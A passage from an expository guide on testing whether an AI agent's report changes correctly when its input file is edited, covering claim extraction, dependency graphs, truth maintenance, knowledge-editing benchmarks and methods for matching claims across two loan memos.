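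Extractors rarely invent claims, but some omit many. Omissions matter more in a comparison than in a single report, because an unchanged detail that is extracted from only one of the two outputs looks like an addition or deletion. If an extractor captures 87.6% of details and misses the rest at random, this would happen to about 22% of unchanged details (2 × 0.876 × 0.124). The real figure is probably lower, because an extractor is likely to miss the same sentence twice if the wording is the same. But agents often reword their reports, and then the omissions may differ.

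All these rates are for factual statements, and language models did much of the judging. None of the studies measured how well an extractor captures recommendations or hedged conclusions. A tester who changes the selection instructions to keep such statements should check a sample by hand before trusting the results.

### Treating the two memos alike

The tester should use the same extractor for both memos, with the same model version, instructions, amount of context and other settings. A change in any of these can alter the number of claims, as the wide differences between methods show. If the tester improves the instructions after reading the second memo, they should rerun the extraction on the first memo too.

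The tester should also hide from the extractor which memo came from the edited file and what the edit was. A model told that earnings have fallen may classify an ambiguous sentence as a warning or list a decision that the agent never made. The tester can remove labels such as "original" and "edited" from the files and process each memo in a separate session, in random order. Anyone who corrects the lists should work under the same conditions.

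Even with fixed settings, a language model may not return the same list twice. To measure this, the tester runs the extractor again on the same memo and counts the claims that appear on only one of the two lists. For lists A and B, a simple measure is

instability = (claims on only one list) / (distinct claims on A and B together)

An extractor's instability can be measured by running it twice on the same memo and calculating the share of distinct claims that appear on only one list. This is a standard way to compare two sets, applied here to extraction for illustration, and it requires a method for matching claims. Suppose the first extraction of a long memo gives 50 claims, the second gives 52, and 48 are on both lists. There are 54 distinct claims, and 6 are on only one list, so the instability is 11%. Both lists come from the same memo, so the agent caused none of this difference. If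 the lists for the original and edited memos also differ by about 11%, the extractor alone could account for the difference. The tester should then reread the passages behind the unmatched claims before attributing any change to the agent.

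## Deciding which claims the altered input should change

After listing the claims in each memo, the tester can decide which ones the edit should change. Restating claims are poor evidence of reasoning, because an agent can get them right by copying the new name and earnings figure. Independent claims should stay the same, so an agent that writes the same memo every time will get them right. Only dependent claims show whether an agent used the new earnings or just repeated them.

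A score that counts every claim equally hides an agent's failure to update the few claims that should change. The echoing memo on Marlow Foods is right on four of its seven claims. If a memo had 200 claims and only three should change with earnings, the same agent would score 98.5% and still recommend a bad loan.

A dependent claim need not change every time the fact does, as the smaller cut in earnings to $16m showed. The tester therefore needs to know which claims to reconsider and what each should become after this edit. The tester should write both down before reading the second memo, because a plausible memo can make its conclusions seem like the expected ones.

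### Recalculating, or asking an expert beforehand

Claims about ratios, limits and dates are the easiest to settle because the tester can recalculate them, as in the lending example. Suppose the bank in that example accepts accounts up to 12 months old and the agent writes its memo on 1 September 2026. Changing the accounts' date from 31 December 2025 to 30 June 2025 raises their age from 8 months to 14, so the agent should now reject them in its memo.

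This takes no knowledge of lending, but the tester must have the bank's own formula. If the bank leaves one-off gains out of earnings, a tester who includes them will mark a correct memo as wrong.

Many conclusions have no formula, but an expert can write down the expected change before any run, for example that the recommendation must not become more favourable if earnings fall and nothing else changes. Applying such a rule takes only careful reading. Turk's catalogue of expected changes in cancer treatment works this way, and reference statistics for single-cell data give testers in biology a similar check. The main drawback is the time the expert must spend, and the rules cover only the edits that the expert foresaw.

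### Asking what each file supports

A more general test uses entailment. If F₀ is the original file, F₁ the edited file and c a claim in the first memo, the agent should drop or change c when

F₀ entails c, and F₁ does not entail c

This way of writing the test is an illustration, but programs have long made the same check. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990), a survey of such programs, describes a function called *follows-from?*, which takes a statement and a set of facts and returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". A user can run it on the same statement with two large sets of facts that differ in only a few places, as a tester does with two versions of a loan file.

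McAllester separates general rules from observations. When diagnosing a car, a rule might be that the rotor must be turning if the spark plug is sparking, while the observations are about one particular car. In lending, the 4.0 limit and the formula for the ratio are rules, and the firm's figures are observations. The tester has to supply both, because debt of $60m and earnings of $12m do not entail "over the limit" unless the limit is among the premises.

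Each claim then falls into one of four cases.

| Original file entails the claim | Edited file entails the claim | What the second memo should do |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | keep it |
| yes | no | change or drop it |
| no | yes | add it |
| no | no | leave it out, as the first memo should have done |

An edited file that does not entail a claim may contradict it or lack the information to support it. Cutting earnings to $12m contradicts a ratio of 3.0. Deleting the earnings figure leaves the ratio without support, so a good memo would explain that the ratio cannot be calculated.

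A claim can also lose one reason and keep another. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, studied this with a formal version of the test. They call the original evidence E₀ and the evidence that remains after a withdrawal E₁. The correct answers to a question q are

y₀ = f(Cl(E₀), q) before the withdrawal

y₁ = f(Cl(E₁), q) after it

Here Cl(E) is everything that follows from the evidence E under the rules of the task, and f picks out the answer to q. If y₁ equals y₀, the answer should stay the same.

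In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the tester withdraws the priority. Ten open-weight models all chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay. The second figure rose to 74.5% when the models could write a short explanation before answering. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the leading systems may do better.

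Language models often drop a conclusion when only one reason for it has been removed. A tester who asks a model which claims an edit should change may therefore get a list that is too long. The tester should first try the model on some claims that the edit should leave unchanged.

Entailment is also little help with judgments. No file strictly entails that a firm's managers could handle a recession, so the tester needs an expert for claims like that.

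### Tracing a graph from facts to conclusions

The graph for the first lending memo shows the dependencies, with each arrow pointing from a fact or claim to something that depends on it.

```
earnings ($20m) ───┐
                   ├──> ratio (3.0) ───┐
debt ($60m) ───────┘                   ├──> within limit ──> approve
bank's limit (4.0) ────────────────────┘

firm's name (Halden Foods)        sales (through supermarkets)
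```

The tester starts at the edited fact and follows the arrows forward. Every claim they reach is a dependent claim. No arrow leaves the firm's name, so renaming the firm alone is a null edit.

The search for affected claims needs to follow the arrows all the way, because looking one step ahead from earnings finds only the ratio and misses the decision. *Grounded Continuation* (2026), which presents a checker for long conversations with language models, reports the same problem with one-step searches. When the checker had the true dependencies and followed them to the end, it found every affected statement in two sets of tests. Each search took less than a microsecond.

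The idea goes back to the 1970s. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that attaches a justification to each statement it accepts. When one statement changes, the program must determine again whether to accept each statement that depends on it. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) explains the mechanism in more detail, and a fuller paper followed in 1979. Each statement is a node, which is "in" if the program has a valid reason to accept it and "out" if it has none, though an "out" statement is not necessarily false. A node may have several justifications, and one valid justification is enough to keep it in.

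*Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) adapts this rule to the claims in an organisation's shared records. Leaving aside a provision for overriding a claim, the rule is

a claim is supported if, for at least one of its justifications, everything in that justification is supported

The system also bans circular justifications, so two claims cannot support each other with nothing underneath.

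Suppose the bank will lend above its limit if a parent company guarantees the loan, and the Halden file contains such a guarantee. The decision to approve then has two justifications. Cutting earnings to $12m removes one of them, but the guarantee still holds, so approval remains correct. A tester using only the arrows would know to reconsider the decision, but would need the justifications to see that it should stay the same.

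Some justifications in Doyle's system depend on something being absent. For example, a bank might approve a loan unless a creditor has asked a court to close the firm. Adding a sentence that says a creditor has done so removes the support for approval, even though none of the earlier facts has changed. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture* excludes these justifications and requires a source for the absence, such as a record that nobody has submitted a competing bid. A tester can do the same by including a line such as "no court proceedings found" in the original file and editing that line.

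*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) adds an idea from software that updates its results when its data changes slightly. When a value changes, such software marks every result that depends on it as "dirty" and recalculates those results when someone needs them. A dirty result may still turn out the same as before.

Obtaining the graph is harder. In Doyle's design, the program records justifications as it makes deductions, but a loan memo comes without them. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to an agent's memory written in ordinary language. It relies on annotators to supply the links and leaves finding them in raw text to future work.

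The tester can take hints from words such as "so" and "because" in the memo, but should draw the graph from the file and the bank's rules. An agent that ignores earnings might write that it approves the loan because of the firm's reputation. A graph based on that memo would have no arrow from earnings to the decision, so the test would miss the agent's mistake. Anyone can trace a finished graph, but somebody who knows lending should draw it or check it.

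### Whether a changed fact changes what follows from it

Researchers have run a similar test on facts stored inside language models. In knowledge editing, they alter a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that researchers should check related answers as well as the new one. If an edit changes who someone's mother is, the model's answers about that person's siblings should change too. The paper calls these further changes ripple effects, and its benchmark, RippleEdits, tests for them in six ways. The table shows what should happen when the edit gives the singer Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

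| Test | Fact to check | Should the edit affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | the siblings of Nicholas Carminowe | yes |
| Compositionality I | the professions of Prince's siblings | yes |
| Compositionality II | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | yes |
| Subject aliasing | the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | yes |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is Prince's sibling | no |
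| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | no |

Cohen and colleagues decided by hand what should change. They took 54 relations, such as "mother" and "sibling", listed the relations that depend on each one, and wrote a logical rule for working out the new answer. The list for "mother" includes brothers, sisters, aunts and uncles. They checked effects only up to two steps from the edited fact. They also note that nobody has a clear way to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

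They call the number of affected facts the severity of an edit. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and many other facts. In the lending memo, cutting earnings to $12m has a severity of three, while cutting them to $16m has a severity of one because only the ratio changes.

Three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model. The new fact nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting, but much less reliably to logical consequences. With the ROME method on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. This resembles echo, since the new detail spreads to other wordings but often not to the conclusions.

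Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than altering the weights. On popular subjects, it raised the LLaMA model's accuracy on logical generalization from 22.0% to 57.2%. This method is the closest to editing an agent's input, though the models tested are far weaker than current ones.

Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after an edit for each of six combinations of model and method. The model gave its original answer in only 10% to 32% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. A tester who counts every changed claim as a revision would therefore give credit for many errors.

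Logical consequences have remained difficult. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls them the most challenging category and uses logical rules to extend an edit to its consequences. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the benchmark on a newer type of model and found accuracies of 33% and 50% on logical generalization, but these came from only nine and eight edits, respectively.

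Edits can also disturb seemingly unrelated facts, which *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) attributes to similar internal representations in the model. A graph of logical dependence would not predict this. An altered input might likewise disturb independent claims, so they are worth keeping on the tester's list, even though they don't show whether the agent used the new figure.

### A benchmark with answers worked out by rule

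Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied recalculation to whole documents to test whether language models reason from a document or rely on facts remembered from training. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers with invented ones. This gave 12,000 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair had the same structure and required the same reasoning steps.

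Written rules keep each fictitious document consistent. If an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and a group of players must still have at least two members. New values must fall within a sensible range, so a person's age cannot be 800. A solver then finds numbers that satisfy all the rules. Names follow similar constraints, so a country's invented name matches the invented word for its people.

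The answers are formulas, so they update with the document. One question is how many years passed between a country's liberation and the founding of a council. In one fictitious version of the document, the liberation is in 1938 and the founding in 1949, so the answer is 1949 − 1938 = 11.

Each question also belongs to one of three answer classes:

- A variant answer changes when the details change, like a dependent claim or a restating claim about an edited fact.
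- An invariant answer stays the same, like an independent claim.
- A refusal is correct when the document doesn't contain the information, so the model should reply that it cannot determine the answer.

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models. On reasoning questions with variant answers, every model scored lower on the fictitious documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop on a single question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on non-numerical inference. On questions with invariant answers, only three of the nine models showed a clear drop, and the results for refusals were mixed. The table shows four of the models.

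| Model | Accuracy, real documents | Accuracy, fictitious documents | Change on variant reasoning questions | Failures that gave the real-world answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | −7.8 points | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | −8.0 points | 1.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | −8.1 points | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.3% | 76.9% | −6.6 points | 3.2% |

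The last column covers reasoning questions with variant answers that a model got wrong in the fictitious version. If models were reciting from memory instead of reasoning, many of these errors would match the original article's answer, but between 1.0% and 3.2% did. In four models, the share was about as low when the researchers kept the real names and changed only numbers and dates, which is closer to a typical edit of a loan file.

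Familiar content therefore helps models, but rarely because they recall a stored answer. Some of the drop may come from difficulty reading unfamiliar details rather than from reasoning, since accuracy also fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points on variant questions whose answers appear word for word in the document. A tester who renames a well-known firm and cuts its earnings in the same edit could mistake that difficulty for a failure to recalculate.

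The benchmark took about 200 hours of human work, or two hours per document. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, rules, questions and answers, and 15 people who knew the field checked them. Nearly half of the question-and-answer pairs needed human correction. An audit still found 15 subtly faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at that time. The labour averages about a minute for each of the 12,000 pairs, but a tester with a single loan file has to do all the preparation for one document. Each MemoReason question also needs only one short answer, while a tester of memos first has to find the relevant claims in a long text.

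### Edits that contradict the rest of the file

An edit can leave behind facts that still imply the old value. Suppose the Halden file also gives sales of $200m and a profit margin of 10%, which together imply earnings of $20m. If the tester changes only the earnings line to $12m, the edited file supports both figures. An agent that keeps the ratio at 3.0 may have noticed that the new figure looks like a typing error, and an agent that reports the conflict does better than one that uses $12m without comment. Neither response counts as a carried-over claim.

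Park and colleagues make a related distinction between withdrawing a fact, which leaves the evidence consistent, and adding its opposite beside it, which creates a contradiction. A tester who inserts a note about lower earnings but leaves the old accounts in place creates this kind of contradiction.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its answers to similar cases. An earlier method, which changes one concept at a time, produced medically inconsistent patients when the researchers applied it to breast cancer records. A hypothetical example is a premenopausal patient whose age is raised from her fifties to her seventies while the rest of her record stays the same.

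Instead of inventing patients, they then grouped values such as age into ranges and looked for real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Because these records are real, no expert has to check that they are plausible. But this approach needs a large table of similar cases, and when two features differ, the tester can't tell which one changed the answer. For material that doesn't come in tables, Mayne and colleagues had a strong language model write the edits and make sure that each new case was possible.

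A tester with only one file has to make the rest of the file consistent with the edit. The graph helps here too, this time with arrows between the facts in the file. Earnings of $12m could mean a margin of 6% on the same sales, or sales of $120m at the same margin. Changing the margin is usually safer, because other parts of the memo may depend on sales. The tester also has to find everything else that reflects the old figure, such as a chart, a tax return or a sentence about growth since last year.

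Before running the agent, the tester can check the edited file for contradictions. The systems in McAllester's survey check whether a special statement, "contradiction", follows from the facts. If it does, they trace it to the facts responsible, which here would be the sales, the margin and the new earnings. For an ordinary document, the tester can recalculate every total and ask a reader who doesn't know about the edit to look for anything that doesn't fit.

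Descriptions can also reveal the old facts. Tighidet and colleagues found phrases, such as "the greatest sprinter", that identified the original subject even under an invented name, and made them vaguer. A consistent file may still conflict with what the model remembers about the world. Using an invented or little-known firm avoids this problem. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details in each document, six of seven models did worst with 50% to 80% replaced and recovered by less than one point when everything was fictitious. That recovery is too small to prove much.

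Carrying an edit through a file can also give the agent the answer. If a credit officer's note gives the ratio as 3.0, updating it to 5.0 removes the contradiction, but the ratio then becomes a restating claim, which the agent can get right by copying. It is better to delete the note from both versions of the file and run the agent again on the original, so that it has to calculate the ratio both times.

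## Matching claims across the two outputs

A comparison of claims can fail in the same way as a word diff. "Halden Foods' debt is within the bank's limit" does not entail "Marlow Foods' debt is within the bank's limit", because one firm's debt cannot be inferred from another's. A strict checker therefore finds no match for either claim and reports one deletion and one addition, so a conclusion that the agent carried over looks new. The extractor makes this worse by writing the firm's name into each claim. Nearly every claim then looks new in both the echoing memo and the revised memo, so the tester cannot tell the two agents apart.

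A lax checker makes the opposite mistake. Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral (2019), in *Understanding Roles and Entities*, built pairs of sentences that differ only in a name, such as "Kendall moved to the hallway" and "Peyton moved to the hallway". The correct label is neutral, since the first sentence neither supports the second nor rules it out. After training on a standard collection of examples, BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 8.37% on a test made mostly of such pairs, because it usually labeled one sentence as entailing the other. Training on similar pairs raised the score to 80.55%. A checker without that training would correctly match "Halden is within the limit" with "Marlow is within the limit", but only by accident, and it would also wrongly match claims about two different firms in the same memo.

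### The substitution map

The remedy is to put the first memo into the terms of the edited file before matching anything. A *substitution map* lists each detail that the tester changed, with its replacement:

- Halden Foods → Marlow Foods
- annual earnings of $20m → annual earnings of $12m

Applying the map to the first memo's claims gives the memo the agent would have written if it had only copied in the new details. Every claim in the echoing memo matches this version. The revised memo differs from it only in the three dependent claims.

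Using a map on agents' reports is an illustration, but renaming has a firm basis in logic. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing how well language models reason, includes a test that replaces one name throughout a problem:

(Γ, q) → (Γ, q)[c := c′]

Γ stands for the premises, q for the conclusion, c for the old name and c′ for the new one. If the premises entailed the conclusion before the renaming, they still do after it. This holds only if the tester replaces every occurrence and the new name is not already in use. If the Halden file mentions a competitor called Marlow Foods, the renaming merges two firms, and any comparison between them then compares one firm with itself.

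Changing a figure gives no such guarantee, because $12m and $20m may lead to different conclusions. The map should therefore contain only the details that the tester changed in the file, not the results that the tester expects. If it also contained "3.0 times → 5.0 times", a ratio that the agent had correctly recalculated would match the mapped first memo and look copied.

### Where simple replacement goes wrong

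The same name can appear in several forms. *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2023) describes a routine in which a program finds the names in a passage and swaps each for another of the same type. The program uses the same replacement throughout the passage and keeps inflections, so "Halden's" would become "Marlow's". The map also needs aliases a mask can miss, such as "HF", and the tester should look for them in the first memo as well as in the file. If an edit exchanges two names, the program has to replace both at once, or every mention will end up with the same name.

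The extractor has usually replaced pronouns with names before the tester applies the map, but a new name can change how a model interprets a pronoun. *What's in a Name?* (2020) gives an example from a BERT-based model that grouped mentions of the same person. The model correctly grouped "Chris Hill our ambassador" with "he", but when the ambassador's name was changed to Sam Rusnock, it added "Speaker Gingrich", a different man, to the group. Current models make fewer such errors, and the tester can reduce the risk further by replacing the names throughout the first memo before extraction, so that the extractor processes the same names in both memos. If the edit renames a person, the tester can avoid swapping "he" and "she" as well by choosing a name that takes the same pronouns.

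By contrast, the tester should replace figures in the extracted records, not in the text, because the same figure can mean different things. Suppose Halden is asking for a loan of $20m. Replacing every "$20m" in the memo with "$12m" would also change the loan request, and the second memo, which correctly still gives $20m, would seem to contradict the first. Each entry in the map should therefore specify what the figure measures and for which period. One entry per figure is enough, however the memo writes it, because the records use a single number format.

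### From two lists to matched pairs

Once the two lists use the same terms, the tester can match their claims in four steps. These steps are illustrative and combine parts of several published methods.

1. For each claim on either list, propose several candidates from the other list.
2. Keep the candidates that address the same point, even if they disagree about it. A claim may keep more than one.
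3. Label each remaining pair in both directions as entailed, contradicted or neutral, and compare any numbers by code.
4. List the claims that have no counterpart, separately for each memo.

The first step should keep several candidate matches for each claim, because the most similar one is often not the right match. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) tested this on pairs of texts about the same subject, using an embedding model to rank the sentences of one text by their similarity to a sentence in the other. The top candidate was the right match for 63% of agreements but only 37% of conflicts. The top five included the right match for 92% of agreements and 80% of conflicts. Taking only the top candidate would therefore miss most of the reversed conclusions, which the tester most wants to find. For short memos, the tester can check every pair, since two memos of 50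 claims each have only 2,500 possible pairs.

The second step depends on what the tester asks the model to match. *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that traces claims in an AI answer to claims in scientific papers, gives a model both lists and asks which claims make the same core assertion. It allows several matches for one claim and rejects pairs that only share a topic. In a loan comparison, however, "approve" and "decline" are different assertions, so the decision would appear as an unmatched claim on each list instead of as a reversal.

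Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, avoid this problem by scoring two things separately. Their method, RIVER, measures how far AI agents in a discussion come to share the same information. A model scores from 0 to 1 how closely claims c and d correspond to the same specific proposition, and any score below 0.75 counts as 0. Call the result R. The model also gives each claim a stance score, s. The match between two claims, and the overall score from agent a to agent b, are

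m(c, d) = R(c, d) × (1 − |s(c) − s(d)|)

U(a → b) = average, over all of a's claims c, of the highest m(c, d) among b's claims d

RIVER averages the scores in the two directions, since one agent may mention things that the other leaves out. A claim with no counterpart adds nothing to the total, and a claim whose counterpart takes the opposite stance adds little. To tell an omission from a reversal, a tester should therefore keep R and the difference in stance separate.

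Claim matching may matter less for an overall score as models improve. Jiang and colleagues used human ratings of ten topics to compare RIVER with asking a model directly how far the participants agreed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, RIVER's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.64, and the direct scores at −0.11. With the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.62. Ten topics are too few to settle the matter, and an overall score still can't show which conclusion changed.

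Two claims can also seem to conflict when they are about different things. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026), which aligns claims from several attempts at the same problem, labels claims "incomparable" if they concern different quantities, entities, scopes or conditions. Suppose the first memo gives the ratio of total debt to earnings, and the second subtracts the firm's cash from its debt before calculating the ratio. Each ratio may be right for its own file, and their difference does not show that the agent reconsidered anything.

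Sometimes one claim in the first output corresponds to two in the second. The first memo might contain the claim that the loan meets the bank's limits on debt and on size, while the second contains a separate claim about each limit. The combined claim entails each separate claim, but neither separate claim entails the combined one by itself. The checker should test whether the two together entail it before reporting that the second memo kept only part of the claim.

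### Why entailment has to run both ways

A text entails a shorter version of itself even if the shorter version leaves out something important, so checking one direction is not enough. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a two-way score to check that an edited test sentence x′ still means the same as the original x:

score = min(P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x))

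P is the probability that a trained model assigns to entailment. The score is the lower of the two probabilities, so a failure in either direction lowers it. For memos, it is more useful to consider the two directions separately, because comparing them shows what kind of change occurred. The table gives examples in which the map has already replaced the names.

| First memo | Second memo | First entails second? | Second entails first? | Result |
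|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve the loan | the loan should go ahead | yes | yes | same claim |
| debt is 3.0 times earnings | debt is below 4.0 times earnings | yes | no | less specific |
| debt is below 4.0 times earnings | debt is 3.0 times earnings | no | yes | more specific |
| approve the loan | decline the loan | contradicts | contradicts | reversed |
| debt is 3.0 times earnings | sales are through supermarkets | no | no | not a match |

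*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses finer labels to track what happens to researchers' claims when a language model revises their paragraphs. A second model lists the original claims and marks each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. A claim counts as retracted if the new text denies it or states that nobody has shown it, and as dropped if the new text doesn't mention it. This distinction is also useful for loan memos, because writing "the ratio cannot be calculated" is different from leaving the ratio out.

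When asked to make paragraphs hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the authors' claims and softened 38%, more than any of the other 11 models. Two other trackers also found the most retractions in GPT-6 Astra's versions, but they agreed less about which claims it had retracted. Totals from such a tracker are therefore more reliable than its label for any one claim. The tracker only follows claims from the first text to the second, so a tester has to run it in the other direction to find new claims.

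### Comparing numbers by code

Language models are unreliable at judging whether two numbers match. Aarnes and Setty (*NumPert*, 2025) took real claims from fact-checking sites, altered the numbers and asked models to judge the claims against the original evidence. The table shows how often four models, given no worked examples, correctly rejected claims that were true until the numbers were altered.

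| Alteration | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number with as many digits | 89% | 97% | 91% | 79% |
| Range that excludes the true number | 92% | 93% | 82% | 75% |
| Number raised by 10% and written in words | 86% | 84% | 69% | 57% |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | 33% | 55% | 63% | 25% |
| Number hidden behind # signs | 20% | 26% | 11% | 11% |

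The models often treated a minus sign as a typo, though only 51 claims tested this. When # signs hid a number, the models tended to fill it in from the evidence and accept the claim, which is a reason to substitute figures instead of masking them before a model compares two memos.

Models can also be too strict. When Aarnes and Setty replaced exact numbers with ranges that included them, the claims stayed true, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 44% of them, compared with 83% of the original claims. Adding examples of altered numbers to the prompt made models stricter in general. One model had dismissed the difference between $330,000 in a claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor, but it rejected the claim when given the examples. However, the examples also lowered the share of unaltered true claims that Qwen3-32B accepted in reasoning mode from 86% to 71%.

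Newer models may do better, but a few lines of code can compare two numbers exactly. A difference of 10% can matter a great deal in lending, where it separates a ratio of 3.8, which is within the bank's limit, from one of about 4.2, which is over it. The model should only decide whether two numbers measure the same thing, and the code should then decide whether they are equal. One simple rule, given here as an illustration, treats a and b as equal if

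|a − b| ≤ (uₐ + u_b) / 2

where u is the size of one unit in the last digit shown. For 2.94 and 2.9, the difference is 0.04 and the tolerance is 0.055, so they match. For 3.0 and 5.0, the difference is 2.0 and the tolerance is 0.1, so they don't.

The tolerance also sets a minimum size for the edit. If the tester cut Halden's earnings only from $20m to $19.8m, the ratio would rise from 3.00 to 3.03. If both memos rounded it to 3.0, the tester could not tell whether the agent had recalculated it.

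### FiSCo: claims compared across groups of answers

The closest published relative of this procedure comes from research on fairness. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, present FiSCo, which tests whether a model gives different advice to people of different gender, race or age. It extracts the claims from two answers and checks each claim against the whole of the other answer. The similarity of answers r₁ and r₂ is

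S(r₁, r₂) = (αE + βN + γC) / (E + N + C)

E, N and C are the numbers of claims labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, counted in both directions. The weights are normally α = 1 and β = γ = 0, so the score is the share of claims that the other answer supports.

After the substitution map is applied, the formula gives scores of 14/14 (1.00) for the echoing seven-claim lending memo, 12/14 (0.86) for the partial memo and 8/14 (0.57) for the revised memo. A memo that left out the ratio, the verdict and the decision would score 8/11 (0.73), so dropping the conclusions counts as a smaller change than reversing them.

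Checking a claim against a whole answer removes the need to pair claims, but it can miss a revision when combined with the map. The mapped first memo has earnings of $12m, debt of $60m and a ratio of 3.0, which are inconsistent. A checker that reads the whole memo might accept a revised ratio of 5.0 because it follows from the earnings and debt. Comparing claims in pairs avoids this.

To test the similarity score, Xu and colleagues asked annotators which of two answers was closer in meaning to a reference answer. FiSCo's score matched their choices 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the best embedding method. The annotators often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.395, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The score also depends on the checking model. When three other models replaced the usual checker on 400 pairs of answers, their scores had rank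 correlations of only 0.50 to 0.57 with the original ones.

Since a model's answers vary from run to run, FiSCo compares groups. It collects k answers for each of two groups, such as men and women, and computes the similarity of all k² pairs between the groups and all k(k − 1) pairs within them. Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, then gives

t = (mean between − mean within) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

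where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two sets of similarities, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of pairs. FiSCo reports a difference between the groups if the test is significant at the 5% level.

Xu and colleagues tested this on sets of ten answers, some written for the same imagined person and some for different people. The table compares FiSCo with the BLEU measure that Bouchard designed for use after masking. Its ranges cover the tests on gender, age and race.

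| Correct results | FiSCo | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Different people, difference reported | 75–76% | 60–67% |
| Same person, no difference reported | 63–67% | 58–77% |
| Overall | 70% | 67% |

FiSCo's overall lead is small, even though the people in the test could differ greatly. In one case, a recent graduate represented one group and a professional with over ten years' experience represented the other. The second row is more worrying, because a test at the 5% level should report no difference in about 95% of the comparisons where none exists, but FiSCo did so in only about two thirds.

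A likely reason is that the pairs share answers. Twenty answers produce 190 pairs, and each answer appears in 19 of them, so one unusual answer lowers 19 similarities. Welch's test treats all 190 as independent, which exaggerates how certain the result is. A permutation test that shuffles whole answers between the groups can avoid this error.

FiSCo's published procedure also has no step that replaces names before the entailment check, although the annotators were told to ignore names and ages in brackets. Names may distort the group comparison only slightly, because they differ within each group as well as between groups. Pronouns are a bigger concern, because "he" and "she" differ only between the groups, and a strict checker could count them as a difference in the advice. A substitution map that covers pronouns would remove this effect.

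### Finding the pairs is harder than labelling them

Hossain and Karmaker show which part of the matching is most likely to fail. Their benchmark has about 22,000 pairs of texts, including news reports of the same event and peer reviews of the same paper. A model has to extract the sentences that agree, those that conflict and those whose information is in only one text. They tested 14 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters, and also gave some of them easier versions of the task. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of reported pairs that are correct with the share of real pairs that the model found.

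| Task | Gemma-4-31B, overlaps | Gemma-4-31B, conflicts | Qwen-3-8B, overlaps | Qwen-3-8B, conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a given pair | 90% | 87% | 87% | 75% |
| Pair up the relevant sentences | 68% | 75% | 62% | 47% |
| Find the pairs in the full texts | 61% | 49% | 41% | 19% |

Gemma-4-31B, the best model overall, labelled nearly nine in ten pairs correctly when given them. In a sample of 300 of its errors on the full task, only 5.7% were wrong labels on correctly identified pairs. More often, it missed a pair, linked the wrong sentences or copied the wrong part of the text.

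Two memos by the same agent on nearly the same file should be easier to match than two news reports, and the largest models may do better than these. Training also helps. Qwen-3-8B reached 60% on overlaps and 51% on conflicts after training on the task. Some misses are still likely, and their effect depends on how the tester counts.

If the matcher misses a carried-over claim, the claim appears once as dropped and once as new. A tester who counts unmatched claims as revisions then credits the agent with reasoning it did not do. If the matcher misses a reversed decision, a tester who counts only contradictions gives the agent too little credit.

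Missed pairs and false matches can also cancel out, leaving a total that looks right. On conflicts, Gemma-4-31B found about 55% of the real pairs, and about 49% of the pairs it reported were correct. At those rates, a matcher given 20 real reversals would report about 22, but about half of those would be wrong, and it would miss 9 of the real ones.

The tester can limit the effect of matching errors by pairing the dependent claims by hand, since there are usually few of them and the tester listed them before reading the second memo. The matcher can pair the rest, with unmatched claims kept in a separate category until someone has read them.

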